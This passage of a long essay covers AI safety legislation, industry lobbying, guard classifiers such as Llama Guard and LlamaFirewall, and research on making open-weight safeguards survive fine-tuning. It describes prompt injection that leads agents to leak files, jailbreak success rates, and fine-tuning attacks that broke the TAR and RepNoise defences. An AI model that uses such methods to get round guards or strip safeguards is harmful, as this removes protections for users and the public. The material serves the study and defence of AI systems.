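California's SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. According to Fortune (2024), their developers would have had to limit any significant risks that safety testing revealed, keep a written safety plan, and build in a way to shut the model down completely. The Alliance objected in May 2024 and later published a statement supporting a veto. It argued that the bill would unduly burden open-source development, cut start-ups off from advanced models and leave them more dependent on proprietary ones.

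The Alliance based this on a general principle. It argued in its review of 2024 that the risk of an AI system depends on the application someone builds with it, so laws that make the model's developer responsible for that risk "completely ignore the downstream activities" that determine it. This reasoning is sound for ordinary products, and it also explains why it made sense for Llama Guard to let each operator write its own policy.

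The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a research non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, was one of the bill's three co-sponsors, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The California Assembly's analysis of the bill included a reply to critics. According to that reply, the cost threshold spared smaller developers, and the risk assessments resembled what large companies already claimed to do. Its answer to critics' fear about shutdowns was that developers would need a shutdown capability only for models they controlled, so nobody would download a model with an "immutable kill switch".

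This was a good answer on shutdowns, but open and closed developers still differed, because only a company that hosts its own model can keep limiting a risk after release. The Alliance was therefore right that a duty to limit risks would burden open releases more. Supporters of the bill could reply that the burden was greater because open developers had given up more control, which was the critics' original complaint.

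Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. Wiener then introduced another AI bill, SB 53, which his office described on the California Senate's website as a way to turn the companies' existing voluntary commitments on safety testing into law.

The AI Alliance (2025) made much the same case in New York, in a letter of 10 June 2025 to the leaders of the state legislature about the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). It called the duties on developers "unworkable" and predicted that the bill would be a de facto ban on releasing large open-source models in the state. The Alliance argued that developers would have to forecast an indefinite range of uses and answer for other people's actions. It said that in an open-source setting, deployers and application developers, not model developers, control how the technology is used.

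The letter also included a separate objection to the bill's threshold, which was based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Training becomes more efficient over time, so a later model may be just as capable and still fall below the threshold. This is a fair criticism of a fixed number, but taken alone it supports setting a better threshold and gives no reason to exempt the models above the present one.

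Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) reports that the legislature passed the bill two days later. The National Law Review's *The Coming Battle Over New York's RAISE Act* (2025) quotes its sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, comparing safeguards to seatbelts and airbags. He argued that no parent would let a child ride without them, so people shouldn't accept powerful AI without basic protection. The comparison fits the company with a tutoring app better than it fits the hostile user, because a seatbelt protects the people in the car but does little to stop a driver who means to hit someone.

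The bill's text addressed that case more directly. The version passed in June barred a developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, explained that critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from causes such as a chemical or biological weapon. The Alliance was right that nobody can foresee every use of a model, but the bill's test covered a short list of disasters and applied before release, when the developer still has full control.

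Seger and colleagues had argued that developers should assess an open-weight model before release because they lose control of it afterwards. The Alliance cited the same loss of control to argue that the law should not hold developers responsible for what follows. If legislators accept the Alliance's argument for every kind of harm, only the hostile user will be responsible for misuse, and the police may catch that user too late or never.

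On 23 November 2025, while the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, the Alliance began running advertisements titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". Field put their cost at $17,000 to $25,000 and their potential audience at more than two million people. More than 150 parents wrote to Hochul asking her to sign the bill unchanged. In December she instead signed a rewritten version that dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models, gave companies more time to report safety incidents and reduced the fines.

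It is hard to say how much the Alliance contributed to that outcome. Its spending was small, and other opponents were active, such as Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

### Whether the lobbying discredits the tools

AI safety researchers seem to have said little in public about the Alliance by name. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund supported SB 1047, which the Alliance opposed, but this support was not a judgement on the living guide or the reference stack.

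Shah, who studies information systems, made the most direct academic comments, on the day of the launch. The cynical view, he said, was that Meta had missed its chance to lead in AI and was getting others to sign up with it. He also said it "would be great" to have an alliance focused on doing things responsibly. Lazzaro asked whether the project might mainly benefit the incumbents, but thought members such as CERN and the universities gave it some balance.

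Field's report on the New York campaign gives some grounds for suspecting that the Alliance's safety work was only cover for its lobbying. Field described the Alliance as presenting itself as a non-profit focused on safety and ethics while paying for advertisements against a safety bill. Field also asked nine of its academic members whether they knew about the advertisements. Only Northeastern University replied, and it did not comment in time for publication.

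The Alliance's lobbying is weak evidence against the tools themselves. A guard classifier catches the same share of harmful prompts regardless of its sponsors' position on the RAISE Act, and anyone can download it and check. Many contributors also had no part in the campaign, and the Alliance's advertisements in New York did not make EleutherAI's test software less accurate. The survey also counts in the working group's favour, because a group interested only in publicity would be unlikely to report that its own members distrusted the available benchmarks.

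The lobbying matters more where the work depends on judgement, such as deciding which risks belong in a taxonomy or which tools belong in a catalogue. An organisation that opposes duties on model developers has a reason to concentrate on risks that deployers can manage, and the Alliance's projects did so. Its members may sincerely believe that safety depends on the application, which would lead them both to build tools for application developers and to oppose laws aimed at model developers. The omission is the same whatever the motive, and readers can see it by checking the projects' contents.

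The lobbying also bears on whether voluntary work is enough. In its New York letter, the Alliance warned that the bill's paperwork would "distract from existing risk identification and mitigation efforts". That argument depends partly on how good those efforts are. The Alliance was presumably referring mainly to the model developers' work. But its own contribution, by the end of that year, was a guide, a survey and a set of evaluation projects with little visible use, and none of them dealt with people who strip the safeguards from a model. That is too little to support a case against the bill, though the work may be sound for the companies it was meant to help.

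### The reorganisation and the turn to sovereign AI

At the launch, IBM's Darío Gil told Fortune (2023) that the founders were still working out how to govern the Alliance and might create an external non-profit. On 20 June 2025, ten days after the New York letter, the AI Alliance (2025) announced that it had split into two organizations. One was a research and education lab under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers charities and limits their lobbying. The other was a technology and advocacy association under section 501(c)(6), which covers trade associations and lets them lobby freely for their members.

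Annunziata of IBM and an unnamed representative of Meta co-chaired both boards, although the split in principle separated the people who build safety tools from the people who campaign against bills. The lab also had directors from MLCommons and Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web.

Meta seems never to have filled its board seats. In April 2026 the AI Alliance's *Leadership* page still had "To be announced" beside Meta's name on both boards. By August the updated list had no seat for Meta, and Annunziata chaired the lab alone. Yann LeCun had joined the lab's board, but he had left Meta, where he was the best-known AI scientist, to found a start-up. By the end of November Annunziata was also gone from the list, which named no one on the association's board. IBM's presence had shrunk, but the Alliance's European lead still worked at IBM Research in Zurich.

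The Alliance has not explained Meta's absence, which coincided with a change in Meta's plans. *It's everyone but Meta in a new AI standards group* (2025) reported in December 2025 that Zuckerberg intended to make the company's best models proprietary. But he was defending open models again in August 2026, so Meta's absence does not prove that it had given up on open weights.

The Alliance kept growing, and in July 2026 it had 205 member organisations in 29 countries, according to Stony Brook University's *The Next Era of the AI Alliance*. But its attention had moved to Project Tapestry, which it launched in April to let organisations around the world pool data and computing power and build open models together. The Alliance promoted the project as a way to achieve "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can inspect and control for itself. In September it announced the project's first technical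 milestone and wider collaboration in *Project Tapestry Gains Momentum for Sovereign AI During UN General Assembly Week* (2026).

Safety, the AI Alliance's first priority in 2023, had become much less prominent. The Alliance's four-point summary of a July webinar on its future covered the case for open AI, the trade association, Project Tapestry and an invitation to join, but did not mention safety. The five most recent entries on its *Blogs* page in November were about Project Tapestry, sovereign AI and the organisation's direction. The evaluation projects had not closed, and the *Trust and Safety Evaluation Projects* page was still online in June. Wampler, who had led the safety group for IBM, was now the Alliance's head of technology. By then a different coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, had taken up the security of open models. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form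 Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported that it had formed in July. Nvidia, one of the companies that had stayed out of the AI Alliance in 2023, led the new coalition.

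## Larger toolkits and independent tests of them, 2024 to 2026

While the AI Alliance collected other organisations' tools, Meta kept expanding its own toolkit. By April 2025 it had released a filter for prompt injection, a checker for insecure code, three more generations of Llama Guard, and LlamaFirewall, which combines several checks to protect AI agents. Google, IBM and OpenAI also published guard classifiers. These tools filled several gaps in the first Purple Llama release, but later figures, some of them Meta's, show that a guard can miss far more than its launch scores suggest.

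### Meta's argument for protecting the whole system

Meta explained why it offered add-on safeguards in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical report on a family of models with up to 405 billion parameters. Meta argued that companies often build language models into larger systems, and that the software around a model can apply safeguards that are more flexible than safety training. For instance, a developer can filter for only some kinds of harm without retraining the model. Meta still trained Llama 3 to refuse harmful requests and presented the filters as a supplement.

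This argument holds up well for a company with a tutoring app, because the company controls the whole system and knows what its pupils should see. It does not address the critics' objection about hostile users, and Meta did not claim that it did. Meta warned in its report that malicious developers might find new ways to jailbreak the models.

If safety depends on the whole system, whoever assembles that system is responsible for much of the safety work. The AI Alliance reached the same conclusion when it lobbied against SB 1047. A careless deployer may not realise that they have this responsibility.

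### What each tool checks

The main parts of the toolkit, as it stood in April 2025, look for different problems at different points in a system.

| Tool | What it looks for | Where it works | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Harmful text and images, in 14 categories | Users' prompts, the model's answers, or both | 12 billion parameters |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Jailbreaks and hidden instructions | Text that reaches the model from users or outside sources | 86 million or 22 million parameters |
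| AlignmentCheck | Signs that an agent has strayed from the user's goal | The agent's reasoning and actions while it works | Runs on Llama 4 Maverick, a large general-purpose model |
| Code Shield | Insecure coding patterns | Code the model writes, before anyone uses it | A set of rules, with no model |

Meta expanded Llama Guard mainly to cover more kinds of harm and input. Versions 2 and 3 came out in 2024. For version 3, Meta used 13 hazard categories from an industry taxonomy and added one for abuse of a code interpreter, the tool that lets a chatbot run programs. Biological and chemical weapons now had a separate category from guns, and the classifier could flag help with hacking as a non-violent crime. Meta also trained version 3 on languages other than English and offered a compressed copy that was over 40% smaller and almost as accurate. One variant of version 3 could check prompts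 with a single image, and version 4 handled both text and images in one model and could check several images at once.

Prompt Guard, from 2024, was a response to Willison's point that Purple Llama had no defence against prompt injection. It is small enough for a company to run on all incoming text at little cost. In Meta's tests, it caught more than 99% of attacks similar to its training examples and wrongly flagged less than 1% of harmless text. It did worse on indirect injections, the kind that had worried Willison, catching 71.4% and wrongly flagging 1% of harmless text.

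Code Shield used the insecure-code detector from CyberSecEval as a live filter. *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that 96% of Code Shield's warnings were correct and that it caught 79% of the insecure code in a labelled test set. Those figures are close to Meta's 2023 findings for the detector.

### What filtering gains and costs

Whether a company is willing to keep a filter on depends partly on how many harmless requests the filter blocks. Meta measured this by running its largest Llama 3 model with and without Llama Guard 3. It counted violations (harmful answers that reached the user) and false refusals (harmless requests the system refused). The figures below are changes relative to the model without the filter, so an increase of 102% means false refusals roughly doubled.

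| Language | Violations, filtering answers only | False refusals, filtering answers only | Violations, filtering prompts and answers | False refusals, filtering prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −75% | +25% | −86% | +102% |
| German | −60% | +14% | −77% | +37% |
| Hindi | −54% | +14% | −71% | +62% |
| French | −45% | +4% | −59% | +29% |
| Thai | −39% | +8% | −51% | +39% |
| Italian | −34% | +5% | −48% | +29% |

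For English, checking only the answers removed three quarters of the violations with a modest rise in false refusals. Checking only the prompts removed about as many (76%) but raised false refusals by 95%. The card for Llama Guard 4, reproduced in Nvidia's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, suggests a reason. A filter on answers lets the main model respond first, and the model may respond safely to a bad prompt. Companies worried about annoying customers therefore have a good reason to start by checking answers.

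*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested Llama 3 on requests related to cyberattacks, with and without Llama Guard 3 as a filter. Llama 3 alone refused almost none of the requests that looked suspicious but were harmless. The system refused 2% of them when the filter checked only answers, and 10% when it checked both prompts and answers. Checking both cut violations by about half (50.4% for the largest Llama 3 model and 53.9% for the 70-billion-parameter version).

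Meta's next figures show how much these scores depend on the test. In the 2024 report, Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of harmful English answers and raised false alarms on 4% of safe ones. In 2025, Meta tested Llama Guard 4 on an in-house set, where it caught 69% of harmful English answers and raised false alarms on 11% of safe ones. Those rates were 4 and 3 percentage points better than Llama Guard 3's, so on the new test the older classifier caught only about 65% of harmful answers and raised false alarms on about 14% of safe ones. The new test gave each category of harm equal weight, so the harder categories may have counted for more.

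Languages other than English remained a weakness. Across seven of them, Llama Guard 4 caught 43% of harmful answers, slightly fewer than its predecessor, although it wrongly flagged only 3% of safe ones. A company serving customers in Thai or Hindi therefore cannot rely on the English figures.

### Protecting agents

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by itself, such as searching the web, editing files or sending messages. Prompt injection is especially dangerous for agents because they read a lot of outside text and can act on it. In *LlamaFirewall*, Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) presented Meta's tool as a final layer of defence for agents and said that Meta used it in production.

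LlamaFirewall runs Prompt Guard 2 on incoming text and Code Shield on the code an agent writes. Between the two, AlignmentCheck compares the agent's reasoning and actions with the user's original request and stops the agent if it departs from that request. If a user asks an agent to find a hotel and it starts emailing private documents to a stranger, AlignmentCheck should stop it, even if Prompt Guard 2 missed the instruction that caused the agent to do this.

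LlamaFirewall cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, from 17.6% to about 1.7%, according to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's site. Vaughan reports that it also lowered the agents' usefulness score from 47.7% to 42.7%. AlignmentCheck alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.9%, but it needed more computing power because it uses a large model to check another. On a private Meta dataset, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks and raised false alarms in 2.5% of harmless cases. Chennabasappa and colleagues still described it as experimental.

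Meta offered a 22-million-parameter version of Prompt Guard 2 for companies with tight budgets. Meta said in *Sharing new open source protection tools and advancements in AI privacy* (2025) that this version could cut latency and computing costs by up to 75% compared with the larger one, with little loss of performance.

The AgentDojo result is impressive, but the benchmark is older than LlamaFirewall, so nobody wrote its attacks to beat this defence. A real attacker can download LlamaFirewall and practise against it. Researchers have evaded some guards soon after release, and the model card for Llama Guard 4 warns that attacks could bypass or alter the classifier.

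Even so, these checks have an advantage over content filters, because the person running an agent is often the one an attack would harm. Someone running an agent on a private machine has good reason to keep Prompt Guard on if a hidden instruction could be used to steal their files. The critics' objection that users can remove safeguards matters much less in such cases, though it applies in full when the person running the agent is using it to attack someone else.

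### Learned categories and written policies

Other developers' guards differ from Llama Guard mainly in how they get their rules. At one extreme, a developer labels thousands of examples under a policy and trains a classifier on them, so the classifier learns the policy only from the labels. Such a classifier can be fast and accurate, but changing the rules requires new labels and retraining. At the other extreme, the operator writes a policy and gives it to the guard along with each message.

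| Guard | Sizes (parameters) | Harms learned in training | Rules the operator can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ShieldGemma (2024) | 2, 9 and 27 billion | Six, including hate speech, harassment and dangerous content | The prompt contains a definition of the harm in question |
| IBM's Granite Guardian (2024) | 2 and 8 billion | Ten risks, from violence to answers that the supplied documents do not support | Definitions of further risks |
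| OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) | 20 and 120 billion | No fixed list | The whole policy |

Google's team trained *ShieldGemma* (2024) on 10,500 mostly synthetic examples in English. For each check, the software puts a principle such as "No Hate Speech" and its definition into the prompt, and the model answers yes or no. The training covered only six types of harm, although the prompt looks like a written policy. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) combined a longer list of learned risks with support for custom ones. Its list includes several faults unrelated to harmful content, such as a chatbot contradicting the company documents it was given.

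OpenAI went furthest in using written policies. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons in writing about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. The operator can read the reasoning and rewrite the policy if the verdict looks wrong. OpenAI's example is a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating, a subject ordinary safety classifiers have no category for.

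Llama Guard falls between the two extremes. The first version took its categories from the prompt, and Meta described version 4 as customisable. Yet *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark published in August, lists gpt-oss-safeguard as supporting user-defined categories, but not ShieldGemma or any version of Llama Guard. The disagreement is probably about how well customisation works. A classifier will accept any definition the operator types in, but if nearly all its training examples came from one list, it may classify other harms poorly.

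Written policies have drawbacks too. OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning takes time and computing power. In some of its product launches, safety reasoning had used as much as 16% of total computing power. OpenAI limits this computing by using small, fast classifiers to select content for closer review.

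There is also some evidence that reasoning can make a guard less effective in use. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared safety classifiers with and without a reasoning step, and found that reasoning raised overall accuracy but could lower recall at critical operating points. A company runs its guard at one threshold, often a strict one, and at that threshold a guard with better average accuracy may catch fewer harms.

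The policy also has to be good, and small companies may not know how to write one. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) offered ready-made teen safety policies as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. The company with the tutoring app could start from these.

### ROOST

OpenAI prepared gpt-oss-safeguard with help from Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a non-profit that develops free safety software for online platforms. ROOST started at Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics and launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 February 2025, according to its *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025).

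ROOST's backers included Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI, the gaming company Roblox and the chat service Discord. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was a founding partner. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) put the money raised at more than $27 million, and François's *Launching ROOST* put it at $28 million. The first priority was child safety, especially tools to find, review and report child sexual abuse material.

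For gpt-oss-safeguard, ROOST helped identify what developers needed, tested the model and worked on the documentation. It also set up a community where safety teams share their experience of using open models. In July 2026, ROOST and the Montreal AI institute Mila released an early version of a guard meant to stop chatbots from encouraging young people to kill themselves. Mila (2026) described the guard as the first concrete tool from a partnership the two had announced a month earlier.

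Mila's founder, Yoshua Bengio, led the *International AI Safety Report*, which raised doubts about safeguards on open-weight models. Those doubts do not conflict with Mila building this safeguard, because a company whose chatbot talks to distressed teenagers has no reason to remove it.

### Tests by outsiders

Developers tend to report that their own guard does best. Google's team found that the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma beat the first Llama Guard by an average of 10.8% on two public datasets, using the same precision-recall measure that Meta had used. The team's table also showed that Llama Guard 2 did worse than the first version on ToxicChat, with an F1 score of 0.471 against 0.616. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, and a perfect score is 1.

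*Poly-Guard* (2025) compared guards from several developers on its own tests, built from written policies in many fields. One part covered the EU AI Act and included single requests and longer conversations. The figures below are averages of 27 scores for each guard.

| Guard | Average F1 on the EU AI Act tests |
|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3 billion parameters) | 0.679 |
| Granite Guardian (5 billion) | 0.633 |
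| LLM Guard, another open-source tool | 0.508 |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.117 |
| ShieldGemma (2 billion) | 0.000 |

The smaller ShieldGemma scored zero on all 27, so it caught almost none of the violations. The larger one did reasonably well on two of them, at 0.65 and 0.69, and poorly on nearly all the rest. Even the best guard, with an F1 of 0.679, missed many of the violations, or roughly a third if its precision and recall were about equal.

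Google trained ShieldGemma to detect content such as hate speech and violence, which has little to do with the practices the EU AI Act restricts, such as social scoring, so a poor result on the Act's rules does not make the model useless. Meta gave a similar reason for leaving competitors out of its Llama Guard 4 tests, saying that their policies did not match its own. But a company that installs ShieldGemma could easily assume from its good published scores that it covers whatever the law prohibits. The only safe way to check is to test a guard on the rules it will have to enforce. Model size is also a poor guide, since the smaller Granite Guardian did better than the larger one.

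Agents add another difficulty. Mozilla.ai pointed out in *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* that most open guards were trained to judge a system's inputs and outputs. An agent may take many steps in between, reading files and calling other programs, and a guard trained on finished conversations may not recognise an attack during those steps. AlignmentCheck is meant to cover them, but the evidence for it comes mainly from Meta.

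### The UK AI Security Institute's assessment

In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025), technical researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute reviewed what such tools can do for open-weight models. They divided safeguards into those that are part of the model, those that run beside it, and procedures such as audits and staged release. They said safeguards that run beside the model "can be trivially disabled".

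The institute nevertheless saw three uses for them. They protect against accidental harm, they give companies something to build into products, and they can stop unsophisticated people who want to misuse a model. Such a person may use an app with its filter on because they do not know how to run the model any other way. This protection will weaken if someone else shares a version of the app without the filter.

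For open-weight models, the institute's researchers gave top priority to filtering dangerous material out of the training data and to audits with full access to the model, which can measure what it would do after hostile modification. Guard classifiers were not among their top priorities. They called their ratings best guesses and said no existing method offered a hard guarantee of safety.

The assessment's conclusions largely match what the critics said about hostile users and what Meta said about product builders. They apply to a whole class of safeguards and do not single out Llama Guard or any other product.

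The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports the institute's later estimate that open models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months. Hostile users can leave out a filter, and that matters more when the model is more capable.

### Muse Glimmer and the state of Meta's toolkit

Meta still distributes Llama Guard but seems to have stopped developing it. Version 4, from April 2025, was still the newest Meta guard that *TRACE* listed in August 2026. The toolkit's web page, Meta's *Llama Protections*, was online in May 2026, but the latest release it described was CyberSecEval 4, also from April 2025. Meta does not appear to have announced an end to the project, and companies can still use the existing versions.

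The clearest sign of a change was that Meta listed no guard among the files it released with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 10 August 2026. The list contains the model, compressed copies, an image encoder and a small model that speeds up its answers. For Llama 4, Meta had pointed developers to Llama Guard, Prompt Guard and Code Shield, as *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) notes. Muse Glimmer was Meta's first open-weight model since Llama 4, 16 months earlier, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), and was released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence while Meta's best model stayed proprietary.

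Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, a model card from the same month, repeats the whole-system argument. It strongly recommends using the model within a system that has "additional guardrails", and suggests asking a person to confirm actions that an agent cannot undo. It says that Meta tested the model with filters on prompts and answers, but does not name the filters or recommend a particular guard classifier. The safeguards included in the download are in the weights, which Meta trained to refuse harmful requests, resist prompt injection and be careful with private information.

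That training still leaves many attacks for other safeguards to stop. On Siren AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, 28.4% of attacks succeeded against Muse Glimmer, compared with 25.6% against Google's Gemma 4 and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6, two rival open models.

The omission matters because Meta built Muse Glimmer to run agents on personal computers, as Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) emphasised at the launch. People may download the model and a program to run it themselves, with no company's safety team involved. Many of them would probably accept protection against hidden instructions if it came with the model, but few will look for it.

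Limited memory is another obstacle to adding a large guard. With image input and the speed-up model, Muse Glimmer uses about 20 of the 24 gigabytes on a typical high-end graphics card. Llama Guard 4, compressed to a similar degree, would need roughly 6 more. Prompt Guard 2 would fit easily, since even its larger version has only 86 million parameters, but Meta's model card for Muse Glimmer does not mention it.

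## Attempts to make safeguards survive fine-tuning, 2024 to 2026

The only safeguards included with Muse Glimmer were in its weights, and 2023 experiments on Llama 2 had shown that fine-tuning could cheaply undo that kind of protection. From 2024, safety researchers looked for ways to make safeguards harder to remove. Some trained finished models to resist tampering, but outside testers soon broke the best-known of these defences. Other researchers removed dangerous material from the training data so that a model never learned it. The evidence for data filtering is stronger, at least in biology, although a hostile user can still supply the missing information in a prompt.

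### Training a model against simulated attacks

Unlearning is further training that tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model, whereas refusal training teaches the model to withhold it. One common method scrambles the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, whenever the text concerns a dangerous subject. Afterwards the model may answer questions on that subject no better than chance, but a little fine-tuning usually restores most of the knowledge.

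Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make unlearning last. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, whose advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 1047, so some of the people behind this technical remedy had ties to the legal one too. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), works like this:

1. The developer applies ordinary unlearning to the model.
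2. The training program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker might. A step is one update of the weights.
3. It measures how much the attacked copy has relearned.
4. It adjusts the original model so that the same attack would restore less, and so that the model still handles harmless text well.

The program runs through the last three stages 750 times. Each time, it tries to reduce a total "loss", a number that is high when the model does badly:

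total loss = λ₁ × average of L_tamper(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

- θ stands for the model's weights, and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. The average covers attacks that the program draws at random from a prepared set.
- L_tamper is the tamper-resistance loss, which the program measures on dangerous text. It is low when the attacked model spreads its guesses about the next token evenly, as a model would if it knew nothing about the subject.
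- L_retain covers ordinary ability. It adds the model's prediction error on harmless text to a penalty for any change in its internal activations on that text.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two goals. Tamirisa and colleagues used 4 and 1 for biology and cybersecurity, and 3 and 1 for chemistry.

The choice of L_tamper made a large difference. An earlier approach maximized the attacker's prediction error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. When they rewarded evenly spread guesses instead, the model disrupted the whole simulated attack.

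TAR's developers tested it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions cover expert knowledge related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. The post-attack scores in the table are averages over up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, usually 500 steps long. RMU is an earlier unlearning method.

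| WMDP subject | Original model | RMU, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

The attacks restored nearly everything that RMU had suppressed but very little of what TAR had suppressed. But TAR also lowered the model's score on general-knowledge questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points, and it was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against a TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one.

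Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against some attacks, including cheaper kinds of fine-tuning that change only a small part of a model. They also assumed that an attacker would not spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, since anyone with that much money could train a model without safeguards.

### Why the durability claims proved fragile

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, December 2024) re-examined TAR and a similar defence called RepNoise. Xiangyu Qi had also led the 2023 fine-tuning experiments on Llama 2. RepNoise's developers had reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues tested the models each team had published, using only the kinds of attack that team said its defence could resist.

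Random variation in fine-tuning, such as the order in which the model sees its examples, was enough to break both defences. The original RepNoise tests had switched this randomness off. Qi and colleagues switched it on and ran the same attack five times. At two of the settings they tried, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

TAR had the same problem. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third brought the biosecurity score to only about 45%. When Qi and colleagues repeated each attack with five random seeds (starting numbers for a computer's random choices), the most successful run of each attack brought the score above 60%.

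The original figures fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, so these results do not contradict them. The results do show that a single run, or an average, is the wrong measure for a hostile user, who can try repeatedly and keep the best result. For example, a hypothetical attack that works one time in five would succeed at least once in ten independent tries with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

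The attacks also became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used standard program or slightly altered the settings. The first published TAR model revealed some of its knowledge even without fine-tuning. Its biosecurity score rose from about 25% to more than 45% when the testers put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers.

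TAR's developers had meanwhile released a second version that fixed this weakness, but it often produced nonsense in reply to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama 3. It also answered 18.8% of the harmful requests in a general safety test, up from 4.3%, probably because the new training had weakened the old refusal training.

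The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version, which cites their critique, claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

Qi and colleagues compared a good durability claim to the rating on a burglar-resistant safe, which certifies that the safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. In their view, developers of safeguards should be just as specific about which attacks they have tested. They added that a defence too weak to stop a determined attacker could still help careless deployers by preventing ordinary fine-tuning from accidentally removing safeguards.

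### *Deep Ignorance* and data filtering

Unlearning has to suppress something the model already knows. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would resist tampering better if data filtering had kept it from ever learning the material. The researchers worked at EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's assessment that month gave data filtering top priority for open-weight models, so the recommendation and the main experiment behind it are not fully independent.

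The filter had to use little computing power because a modern training set contains hundreds of millions of documents. The researchers used a Llama model to extract a list of telltale terms from 24,453 documents on subjects close to biological threats. They then ran a simple text search and kept every document that contained fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the total. They used a small classifier, trained on roughly 198,000 labelled examples, to choose which of the remaining documents to remove. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

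O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered data. For the first 500 billion tokens of the filtered models' training, they used a stricter rule that skipped the classifier and dropped every document the text search had flagged. This removed 8.4% of all documents, including a lot of ordinary science. In the final phase, they kept the strict rule for one filtered model and used the classifier for another to keep flagged documents that were harmless.

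The researchers found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so a model could appear to have biology knowledge it lacked. They therefore kept only 868 questions that three other models could not guess from the answer options alone. For a harder test of 1,076 questions, they hid the list of options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability.

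The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions, though circuit breaking, a leading unlearning method, reduced scores slightly more. The advantage of filtering appeared when the researchers tampered with the models. The filtered models resisted about 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. Earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps, and often within a few dozen.

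Harmless fine-tuning did not bring the knowledge back either. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores on the biological questions stayed the same, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own lesson material is therefore unlikely to restore dangerous knowledge by accident. This is a clear advantage over the refusal training in Llama 2, which ordinary fine-tuning weakened.

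O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability outside biology in tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. Models protected with TAR had lost much more ability. But the filtered models were small, had not been trained as chatbots and were weaker than other models of their size, so the result may not hold for a leading model. The researchers also noted that stronger attacks than theirs might exist.

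### What the attack cost, and what it left out

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation needed to train a model as 6 × parameters × tokens. For the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, that gives:

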